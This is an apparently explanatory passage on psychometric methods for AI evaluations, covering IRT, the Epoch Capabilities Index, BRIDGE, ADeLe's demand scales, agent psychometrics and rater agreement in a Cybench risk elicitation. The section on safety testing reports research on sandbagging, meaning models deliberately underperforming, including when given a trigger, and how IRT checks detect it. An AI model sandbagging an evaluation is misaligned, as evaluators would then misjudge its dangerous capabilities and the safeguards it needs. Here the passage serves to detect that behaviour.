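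The log-odds are now aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ). On task B they rise from −1.4 for the weak model to 1.4 for the strong one, and on task E they rise from −2.9 to 2.9. The middle model has an even chance on both, so the two tasks are equally difficult, but discrimination is 1 for B and about 2 for E. If a task's discrimination were zero, weak and strong models would do equally well on it, so their results could not be used to estimate ability.

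The difference matters most for rare successes. A model with an ability of −2.8 would solve B in about 6% of attempts and E in 0.4%. Someone who knew only that the tasks were equally difficult would miss this fifteenfold difference in success rate.

In practice, software adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together until they fit the whole table as well as possible. Twenty attempts by one model are much weaker evidence about a task than single attempts by twenty different models, because one model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. METR's type of curve would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent.

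METR chose to fit a slope for each AI system, rather than for each task as in the standard two-parameter model. This needs fewer parameters because there are far more tasks than systems. METR also calculates each system's horizon separately, so adding a new system doesn't change the others' horizons. In standard IRT, adding a system can change them, because every system's results help to set the task difficulties.

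### Learning several features at once

A single ability score can't describe a model that is good at writing exploits and bad at deceiving people. Factor analysis estimates several hidden abilities at once from the correlations between tasks. If the models that do well on one task also tend to do well on another, the two tasks probably draw on a shared ability. The method finds a small number of such abilities, called factors, that account for most of the correlations. It also gives each task a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the task depends on that factor. These loadings are task features that nobody had to define beforehand. However, several sets of factors often fit the same results equally well, and a researcher has to interpret each factor by looking at the tasks with high loadings and deciding what they have in common.

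Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated difficulty from the answers of 192 language models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks measure safe behavior more than capability. Three factors accounted for 77% of the variation between models, and the researchers named them refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They say they "eyeballed carefully" the factor loadings to choose these names, which need more validation.

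The factors also revealed a problem with average scores. Models score higher on two of the benchmarks by refusing harmful requests, and on a third by answering harmless ones. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, so averaging the scores partly cancels out the differences between models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies a similar model to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method with the formula

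score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as before, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can do one can then do most of them.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because models tested on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks' scales. They fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language test, at 0 and its slope at 1, then chose the remaining values to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The published index uses the same approach with newer data and a different numerical scale.

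On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If GPT-4 scored 50% on a benchmark, GPT-5 should score about 74% if the benchmark's slope is 1 and about 96% if it is 3. The leading models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

To interpret the scale, the researchers compared it with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that appeared in both datasets and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. For the individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. The line converts GPT-4's capability to a horizon of 3.8 minutes and GPT-5's to about three hours. One point of capability corresponds to a fortyfold increase in task length.

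A single number doesn't capture the strengths of particular models. Claude models did better than predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Another Epoch researcher looked for a second component in much the same data and found one that combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he called "Claudiness".

The larger limitation for someone designing a dangerous-capability evaluation is that the index estimates one difficulty for each benchmark and none for individual tasks. Cybench, one of the 38 benchmarks, gets a single value, although its challenges range from a few minutes to a day of human effort. The index also depends on how tasks are grouped into benchmarks. If Epoch split one benchmark into two similar halves, its tasks would count about twice as much in every model's score, even though no result had changed. The difficulty estimates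 for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet.

### BRIDGE and the times nobody has measured

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each task and then converts it into human time. It puts METR's 170 tasks in one table with four other benchmarks: Cybench, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) and GDPval (professional office work). About half the cells contain results. It fits a two-parameter IRT model to the table to place every task on one difficulty scale.

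METR's tasks already had human times, so Liu and colleagues plotted the logarithm of those times against the IRT difficulties. A straight line fitted well (R² = 0.81), and each additional point of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. If a task takes people 30 minutes, a task one point harder should take 68 minutes, and a task two points harder about two and a half hours. The line gives an estimated human time for any task in the table, including those that nobody has timed.

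BRIDGE compares its predictions with human times on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours, and BRIDGE's predictions matched these bands better than estimates from plain success rates or from two language models that read the task descriptions. On Cybench, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the first-solve time.

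The Cybench result is less impressive than it sounds. Its R² was only 0.45, and Liu and colleagues left out every challenge that no model had solved. That probably removed many of the longest ones, and estimates fall within a factor of two more easily when the remaining times are fairly similar. The comparison also mixes two kinds of time, because the line was fitted to the typical times of METR's paid professionals, while Cybench records the time of the fastest team in a competition.

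BRIDGE also estimated AI models' time horizons, which doubled about every six months, close to METR's estimate. But it ranked Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch's method ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks explains the difference.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that difficulty and time are related by a straight line. They fitted a curve to data on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for AI systems. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. On groups of tasks left out of the fit, the curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. The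 gain came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too small to be certain.

The flat stretch may partly come from how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of the human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That would lengthen the recorded time without making the task much harder for an AI system.

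For BRIDGE, a flat stretch means that difficulty predicts human time poorly in that range. Two tasks with almost the same difficulty could take people 3 minutes and 25 minutes, and no formula could recover those times from AI results alone. The problem is smaller for longer tasks, where Nguyen and Fithian's line is close to straight. Human time also predicts AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the two are weakly correlated on tasks that involve understanding video.

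### What IRT offers safety testing

Given a model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, IRT predicts which tasks the model should solve as well as how many. A model that fails easy tasks but passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern of results, even if its total score is ordinary. If a fourth model in the invented table solved task C in 10 of 20 attempts but task A in only 1, evaluators would want to know why. The model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). This is a particular concern in dangerous-capability evaluation because a low score can mean that no further safeguards are required for the model.

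Rivera and colleagues tested this idea by instructing models to underperform. A check for unlikely patterns caught 90% of the runs in which models underperformed only on certain categories of question, and 97% of those in which they underperformed only in response to a trigger. It also flagged 10% of honest runs. If one run in a hundred involved sandbagging and the check caught 90% of those, only about 8% of the flagged runs would be real cases. An honest model can also produce an unlikely pattern because it specialises, as Claude models do in coding, or because a task is broken. Evaluators can use the flags to decide which transcripts to read first.

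IRT can also make tests shorter. The most informative task for a model is usually one that it has about an even chance of solving, so an adaptive test chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. For several individual benchmarks, Rivera and colleagues estimated the full score from only about ten questions chosen this way, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Such savings would matter even more for long hacking tasks, but evaluators first need enough results to estimate each task's difficulty.

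A model that underperforms equally on everything is harder to catch because it looks just like a weaker model. Rivera and colleagues detected 84% of these runs with 40 questions by comparing each model's estimated ability with its own earlier results. Comparing its individual answers with its earlier ones raised detection to at least 94%. Both methods need earlier results from when the same model wasn't underperforming, which evaluators won't have if a new model underperforms from its first test.

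## Experts define the features and results set their weights

The weights in SOLVE's formulas are based on judgement, and IRT difficulty estimates don't explain why a task is difficult. The combined approach, in which experts define the features and results set their weights, is meant to avoid both problems.

An expert can see that a challenge requires cryptography and explain why that might defeat a solver, but has little basis for deciding whether cryptography should add half a point or two points to the difficulty score. A statistical fit can estimate that number if there are enough results. Anyone who scores a new task on the same features can then estimate its difficulty before a solver has tried it. Standard IRT can't do this, because it estimates a task's difficulty only from results on that task.

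### The linear logistic test model

The approach has its roots in educational testing, in the linear logistic test model (LLTM). This keeps the Rasch model's formula, in which the log-odds of success are θⱼ − bᵢ, but replaces each task's separate difficulty with a weighted sum of features. With three features, the difficulty of task i is

bᵢ = c + w₁qᵢ₁ + w₂qᵢ₂ + w₃qᵢ₃

Here qᵢ₁, qᵢ₂ and qᵢ₃ are the experts' scores for task i on the three features. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the same for every task and every solver, and the constant c sets the scale's zero point.

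Suppose experts describe hacking challenges by the number of flaws an attacker must combine, whether the source code is hidden (1) or supplied (0), and whether the solution needs cryptography (1) or not (0). Four invented challenges have these scores and difficulties:

| Task | Flaws to combine | Source code hidden | Cryptography needed | Difficulty from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
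| G | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

Tasks F and G differ only in the number of flaws, so one more flaw adds 1.0 to the difficulty. Comparing F with H gives a weight of 1.5 for hidden source code, and comparing F with J gives only 0.2 for cryptography. The constant is −2.0. If the experts had expected cryptography to matter as much as hidden source code, the results would have contradicted that expectation.

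A new task K needs two flaws, hides its source code and involves cryptography. Its predicted difficulty is −2.0 + 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7, so a system with an ability of 1.0 should solve it about 33% of the time. Four tasks are too few for real use, because four unknown numbers will fit any four difficulties exactly. In practice, software fits the weights to pass/fail results from many more tasks.

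For a test of 500 tasks, the Rasch model estimates 500 difficulties, while this LLTM needs only three weights and a constant. But the LLTM gives two tasks with the same feature scores the same difficulty, even if one contains an obstacle that no feature describes. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues add that the LLTM gives each solver a single ability, so it can't show that a system is strong in one skill and weak in another. Its weights also come from a whole group of solvers and may change if the group changes.

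Experts also choose to combine the features by adding them up. Unlike Irregular's smooth maximum, a weighted sum lets low demands offset a high one. Once the designers have picked a formula, they fit its weights to the results, and a poor fit is the only sign that they picked the wrong formula.

### Finding errors in the experts' table

The three middle columns of the table form a Q-matrix, the experts' record of which skills or features each task requires. Many Q-matrices contain only ones and zeros, but the entries can also be counts or levels. If an entry is wrong, the weights will be wrong too, so analysts use the response data to look for mistakes.

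One check compares the difficulty predicted from the features with the difficulty estimated from solvers' results. Suppose the experts give task L the same scores as task F, so the formula predicts −1.0, but the results put L at 0.5. The gap of 1.5 happens to equal the weight of hidden source code. The experts might then find that the organisers had supplied code for the wrong version of the program, leaving solvers with nothing useful to read, and change L's entry for hidden source code from 0 to 1. A similar gap could come from a faulty task. If a group of tasks that share some trait is harder than predicted, the matrix probably lacks a column for that trait.

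Another check uses cognitive diagnostic models, which take a Q-matrix and infer from the results which skills each solver has. If a task needs cryptography, solvers without that skill should do much worse on it than otherwise similar solvers who have it. If the two groups instead succeed in 60% and 62% of attempts, the task's 1 in the cryptography column is probably a mistake.

A matrix with 100 tasks and three features has 300 entries. If analysts try changing every entry and keep each change that improves the fit, some of the "corrections" will only fit chance patterns in the results. It is safer to send suspicious entries back to the experts and test the revised matrix on new results. The checks also depend on most of the matrix being right, because the model uses all of it to estimate which solvers have which skills.

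### ADeLe's scales

ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") is a much larger system of this kind for language models. Zhou and colleagues described it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which they released as a preprint in March 2025 and published in *Nature* in April 2026. ADeLe defines 18 demands that a question can make on a solver. Eleven are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five are areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences.

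The remaining two demands, atypicality and volume, can make a question harder without requiring more skill. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, because a familiar question may be easy only because it appeared in the model's training data. Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as one question are harder to get entirely right than a single addition, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A separate number from 0 to 100 measures how hard it is to guess the answer, which matters for multiple-choice questions.

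Each demand has a rubric with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and each level has three example questions, called anchors. The same question can score high on one demand and low on another. In a well-known psychology test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

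The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. The team used education statistics for these scales, extended the rule to the others and left proper calibration to future work.

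Experts wrote the rubrics, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied each one to all 16,108 questions in the ADeLe battery, which come from 20 existing benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings were close to a consensus among human raters, with an average agreement index of 0.86. The full set of ratings forms a Q-matrix with 16,108 rows, 18 columns and 289,944 entries.

### Reading an ability from one system's results

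Zhou and colleagues measure a system's ability on one demand by plotting its success rate at each level of that demand. They leave out questions on which another demand is higher. Suppose a question requires natural-science knowledge at level 3 and logical reasoning at level 5. A system may fail it because of the logic even if it has the science knowledge, so the question doesn't count towards the science curve. It would count if the logic were at level 3 or below.

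The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* uses Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science as an example. Of the 16,108 questions, 3,785 passed the filter, and the model answered 62% of these correctly. A logistic curve fitted to its success rates at each level crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is defined as its ability. Adding hundreds of copies of each of the 699 level-5 questions would make the test harder and lower the average score to below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the success rate at each level would stay the same.

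Zhou and colleagues formally define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. If a logistic curve crosses 50% at level m and has steepness a, this area is ln(1 + e^(am))/a. With a steepness of 1, the area is 4.02 for a curve that crosses at level 4 and 1.31 for one that crosses at level 1, so the two definitions give nearly the same ability for strong systems. The area can't be negative, even for a weak model that fails most of the easiest questions.

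The filter only partly isolates each demand. A question with logic and science both at level 3 counts towards both curves, so a weakness in logic can still lower a system's measured knowledge of science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on which demands often occur together in the battery. Ability estimates above 5 are also less reliable, because the rubrics don't distinguish levels beyond 5. The curve's shape there depends heavily on an assumption that every system's success rate falls to zero by level 20, and this assumption gets half of the total weight in the fit.

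This method needs the results of only one system, because the rubric supplies each question's level and the system's own answers supply the success rates. ADeLe's designers object that IRT scales depend on other systems' results, so they go out of date as models change. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to tendencies such as risk aversion. The paper explains that the method has become practical because language models can apply rubrics cheaply and an AI system can answer thousands of questions, which is rarely feasible for a person.

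The OECD's AI Capability Indicators of 2025 also place AI systems on scales with described levels, but experts assign those levels to the systems directly. In ADeLe, raters judge only the questions, and the system's level is computed from its answers. Experts who rate systems directly can consider evidence that no common test covers, such as robot demonstrations. An ADeLe level is easier to check, because a critic can re-rate the questions and recompute it.

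Comparing a system's abilities with a benchmark's demands can also explain why it scores well on one mathematics benchmark and badly on another. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on one and 13.3% on the other. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions in the easier benchmark demanded at most level 2 on these scales, while those in the harder one demanded about 4 and sometimes 5. The comparison also suggests that reducing the model's quantitative ability to 3 would barely affect its score on the easier benchmark, but reducing it to 1 would lower the score a lot.

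### Why choose the features in advance?

Factor analysis would derive both the features and their weights from the results. Zhou and colleagues reject this because the factors depend on which models are in the data. They cite two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart, that found different numbers of factors: three in one and a single general factor in the other. They think this is most likely because the analyses used different samples of models.

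A feature may also become important only later. Until 2024, most language models did not work through a problem at length before answering, and scales for reasoning might not have separated them well. A researcher who kept only the features that mattered then could have dropped reasoning just before it began to distinguish new models from old ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat two demands as separate if many tasks could need a lot of one and little of the other, even when the two are correlated in current benchmarks. Defining the features first also avoids the problem that Rivera and colleagues had when they named their factors by inspection.

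The experts may overlook a feature, and the team expects to add more scales. Some of the existing scales also overlap. In the battery, the abstraction scale has correlations above 0.8 with the scales for metacognition and logical reasoning. When two demands nearly always rise together, results provide little evidence about which of them caused a failure, and a statistical fit may divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily.

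The weights also depend on the tasks. Zhou and colleagues predict success by training a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each system's own results. They then shuffle the values of one feature at a time and record how much worse the predictions get. Recognising the limits of one's knowledge mattered most and modelling other minds mattered least. But most of the benchmarks barely require a solver to model other minds, so this result doesn't show that the demand is unimportant. Evaluators testing whether an AI system can deceive people would have to estimate that weight again on suitable tasks.

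ADeLe's first version covers text questions with clear right answers, so it can't yet score a long hacking operation. The ADeLe paper invites others to add scales for safety, and it criticizes safety evaluations for often referring to capability levels that nobody has defined or scaled.

### Predicting the difficulty of coding tasks

Longer tasks, in which a system uses tools and reacts to what happens, are closer to cyber evaluations. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) applied the combined approach to four public benchmarks of such tasks, none of which is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Agents repair real software in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, make programs run faster in GSO, and work at a command line in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Running one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs about $350 to $500, so developers would benefit from a way to estimate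 the difficulty of new tasks without running agents on them.

The researchers first fitted a Rasch model to a table of which agents had solved which tasks. They kept the resulting difficulties fixed and looked for feature weights that reproduced them, using ridge regression. This method chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

Σⱼ (βⱼ − w·fⱼ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where βⱼ is the IRT difficulty of task j and fⱼ is its list of feature scores. The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights, so a feature needs good evidence to get one. The strength of that penalty is λ. For a new task, the predicted difficulty goes into the usual logistic curve together with the agent's known ability. The LLTM would fit everything in one step, which gave much the same accuracy when the team tried it.

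The team wrote rubrics for 28 features and selected 15 by hand that seemed useful across all four benchmarks. The 15 include how much specialist knowledge the task needs, how hard it is to verify a solution, how much of the code a solver must understand, and whether the description hints at the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 of the 15 from the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution. GPT-5.4 scored the other three after exploring the code.

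Ge and colleagues compared the rubric scores with embeddings, the long lists of numbers a language model produces to represent text. Embeddings can contain useful information, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. The baseline predicted each agent's average success rate for every task, so it distinguished strong agents from weak ones but not easy tasks from hard ones. An "oracle", an IRT model fitted to all the results including the held-out ones, showed the best accuracy the approach could be expected to reach. The table gives each method's AUROC on the held-out tasks.

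| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Rubric features | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The rubric features closed about half of the gap between the baseline and the oracle on SWE-bench Verified, and about a third on the other three benchmarks. These 15 understandable scores matched or beat embeddings on every benchmark except SWE-bench Pro. The results may be slightly inflated, because the team chose the features using the same benchmarks, although with a different random split of the tasks. For Terminal-Bench, the judge also saw the designers' difficulty label (easy, medium or hard). The AUROCs also do not measure whether the predicted probabilities were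 accurate.

Much of the useful information came from outside the problem statement. On GSO, features based on the statement alone gave an AUROC of 0.710, no better than the baseline, while the full set gave 0.774. Removing only the reference solution from the full set lowered the AUROC to 0.728. Evaluators who want to predict the difficulty of a task that nobody has solved, as Irregular does in FrontierCyber, would have no reference solution to use.

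The choice of judge mattered on GSO too. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge, the AUROC of the combined predictor fell from 0.804 to 0.701. On the other benchmarks, changing the judge shifted the AUROC by at most about 0.02. Fitted weights can compensate for a judge that scores every task a point too high, but not for one whose scores are only weakly related to difficulty.

In a harder test, the researchers fitted the model on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The rubric features reached 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, against baselines of 0.571 and 0.637. They also beat embeddings on both, and adding embeddings to the rubric features made the predictions worse. This gives some support to human-defined features, since a concept such as specialist knowledge applies to many kinds of task. However, the oracle scored above 0.91 on both, and Ge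 and colleagues call the predicted difficulties a coarse first estimate.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Ge and colleagues estimated an ability for each and added them together:

log-odds of success = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β(task)

This let them combine the four benchmarks' results. The same pairing of model and scaffold rarely appears on two leaderboards, but the same model or scaffold often does. The formula also predicts how a new pairing will perform if its model and scaffold have appeared separately. On such pairings it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench, close to the oracle's 0.949 and 0.935. A baseline that used each task's average success rate scored 0.852 and 0.839.

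The scaffold can make a large difference to the result of an evaluation. The estimated abilities of two scaffolds, ForgeCode and Claude Code, differed by about 1.5, which means that switching from the weaker to the stronger would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 81%. Evaluators who test a model with a weak scaffold may underestimate what an attacker with a better one could do. The individual scaffold estimates are uncertain, however, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once in the data, and when a scaffold has run with only one model, evaluators can't separate its effect from the model's.

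Predicting an agent's ability can also shorten a test. For 30 new pairings on SWE-bench Verified, predictions made before the agent had attempted any task were off by 0.79 points on average. Without the prediction, an evaluator choosing tasks at random needed about ten results to match that accuracy, and the prediction's advantage disappeared after about 40 tasks. Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds. The method also cannot estimate the ability of an entirely new model, so evaluators must still run that model on some tasks.

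## How far do raters agree?

Fixed scales and the combined approach both rely on raters' scores. If two competent people rate the same hacking challenge 3 and 5, its level depends on who rated it, and so does any capability level that evaluators derive from it. Wide disagreement means that some raters are wrong or that they are not all rating the same thing. Agreement doesn't prove that a score is right, since raters who trained together may share a mistake.

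### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of tasks on which two raters give the same answer, but it is misleading when most tasks belong in one category. Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 challenges needs an expert. Both say no to 90 and yes to 2, and they disagree about the other 8, with each rater saying yes to 4 of them. They agree on 92% of the challenges, but on only 2 of the 10 that at least one rater said needed an expert.

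Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had assigned their yeses and noes at random. Each rater said yes to 6 challenges in 100, so pₑ is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and κ is 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If both raters had called half the challenges expert-level and still agreed on 92%, κ would be 0.84. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of tasks. Unweighted kappa also treats ratings of 3 and 4 as no closer than ratings of 0 and 5, although weighted versions give credit for near misses.

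The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + rater variance + error variance)

Rater variance arises when some raters are stricter than others on every task, and error variance is whatever remains. Some versions of the intraclass correlation leave out rater variance, so two raters who always differ by exactly two points can still get a perfect 1.

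The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose that no rater is stricter than another and the error variance is 0.5. On tasks spread evenly over levels 0 to 5, the task variance is 2.92 and the ICC is 0.85. If evaluators keep only tasks near a capability threshold, half at level 3 and half at level 4, the task variance falls to 0.25 and the ICC to 0.33, although the error variance is unchanged. Raters can thus have a high ICC on a broad set of tasks but barely be able to separate the tasks near the threshold, which matter most.

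The third measure, r_WG, applies to one task at a time. It compares the variance of the ratings with the variance to expect if raters picked every level with equal probability, which on a six-point scale is (6² − 1)/12 = 2.92. Suppose five raters give a task 3, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The mean is 3 and the squared differences from it add up to 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of raters, gives a variance of 0.5, so

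r_WG = 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83

Researchers usually average r_WG over many tasks and regard anything above 0.7 as good. The comparison with random choice among all six levels makes agreement look higher than it is, because most people who are unsure of a rating stay near the middle. Raters who ignored the tasks and picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would have an average r_WG of 0.77, above the usual threshold, but an ICC of about zero.

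### ADeLe's agreement test

ADeLe's designers tested how closely five raters agreed when using its 18 scales. According to the preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, all five were among the paper's authors. The designers sampled 50 questions for each scale, 900 in total, and three of the five raters rated each question independently. Their agreement, measured by r_WG, ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales and averaged 0.83. It was highest for three scales, including knowledge of the natural sciences, and lowest for knowledge of the social sciences. People who hadn't helped write the paper might have agreed less.

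The raters then resolved their disagreements with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise. When the three ratings of a question spanned two or more levels, the raters discussed it until they reached a consensus. Otherwise the majority decided. Some disagreements came from misread terms, mainly among raters whose primary everyday language is not English. Others came from questions beyond the raters' expertise or from cultural differences in what counts as common knowledge. In a few cases raters could not explain their own scores afterwards, and Zhou and colleagues suggest they may have been tired.

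Agreement between this consensus and GPT-4o's ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, with an average of 0.86. The preprint calls these figures Spearman correlations in one place and r_WG in others, but the supplement to the *Nature* version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* reports them as r_WG values. They therefore measure how close the ratings were. A Spearman correlation only measures whether two raters put the questions in the same order, so it would not change if GPT-4o rated everything one level too high.

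GPT-4o's 0.86, compared with 0.83 among people, doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a person. The researchers compared GPT-4o with a consensus from which many individual slips had already been removed, but compared the people with each other before any discussion.

An average r_WG of 0.86 is also consistent with sizeable errors. With two ratings per question, a gap of one level gives an r_WG of 0.83 and a gap of two levels gives 0.31. GPT-4o could therefore average 0.86 by matching the consensus on 80% of questions and missing by two levels on the rest, or by missing by one level on about 82% of questions and matching on the rest. Each level is meant to correspond to a tenfold difference in how many people could answer the question.

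According to the supplement, most of the ratings agreed exactly or nearly so, but some were further apart. For a question about the results of fertilization, the human consensus rating for knowledge of applied sciences was 0, and GPT-4o's was 4. The human raters probably counted the question as natural science, which has its own scale. If so, the gap reflects a disagreement about what the applied sciences scale covers rather than a misjudgment of the question's difficulty.

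Other language models also did fairly well as raters. DeepSeek-V3 had an average r_WG of 0.83 with the human consensus, and Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, had 0.74. To check whether GPT-4o agrees with itself, Zhou and colleagues reordered the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions, which should not affect what a question demands, and had GPT-4o rate them again. The average agreement with its first ratings was 0.92, but only 0.74 for everyday knowledge. Some of GPT-4o's disagreement with people must therefore come from its own inconsistency.

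### When experts answer different questions

ADeLe's raters judged what a question demands of a solver. Experts disagree much more about what a solved task would mean for a real attack, which evaluators also need to know. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that the nonprofit SaferAI held to turn results on Cybench, the benchmark of hacking challenges, into estimates of risk.

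The scenario was a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company with targeted emails and now had to develop and install malware. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without a language model, a figure professional forecasters had supplied for another study. Then, for each of five Cybench challenges, ranging from easy to hard, they estimated the probability that the attacker would successfully create malware with the model's help, "assuming that this specific task is the hardest task that the LLM can solve".

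The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a modified Delphi method. Its discussions are meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence without pushing anyone towards consensus, and the organizers average the final estimates. SaferAI split the experts into two groups. For each challenge, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make a first estimate, five minutes to discuss the challenge within their group, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

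Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers excluded two for misreading what was asked. The table gives the final estimates from the study's raw data, where five experts' answers remain for the three hardest challenges.

| Challenge | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
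| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

The groups nearly agreed on the easiest challenge but differed by more than 30 points on the hardest, though estimates within each group were close. If SaferAI had invited only group A, it would have reported near-unanimous agreement among experts that a model able to solve Frog WAF nearly triples the attacker's chance of success.

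Discussion helped produce this pattern. On Just Another Pickle Jail, group A's first estimates ranged from 40% to 60%, and its final ones from 55% to 60%. Group B's two experts moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The experts in each group came closer together, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. Discussion was more helpful on the easiest challenge, where one expert in group B went from 75% to 30%, probably after noticing a misunderstanding.

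Murray and colleagues explain that each group settled on its own reasoning. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the challenges were isolated puzzles, unlike real malware development, which involves many connected problems. Group B also said that few criminals know how to use a model well.

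One member of group B wrote beside the Frog WAF estimate that, after the discussion, they were considering whether the challenge represented a real network more than "is this a hard task". An expert who rates hardness and an expert who rates realism are answering different questions, even if both give a probability of success. Two members of group A also mentioned realism and judged Frog WAF fairly realistic, so the division between the groups was not complete. The wording also left some experts wondering whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and whether the model had one attempt or several.

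The average of the five Frog WAF estimates is 58%, which is 12 points from the nearest estimate. Averaging works well when raters understand a question in the same way and make independent errors, in which case the average of four ratings has half the typical error of one. Here the experts had two incompatible views of what the challenge shows, and adding more experts would not fix that. If fifty experts split in the same proportions as these five, the average would still be 58%, but its 95% confidence interval would shrink from roughly 35–81% to 53–63%. The result would look precise, although no expert's estimate would fall in that range and readers would not learn about the disagreement.

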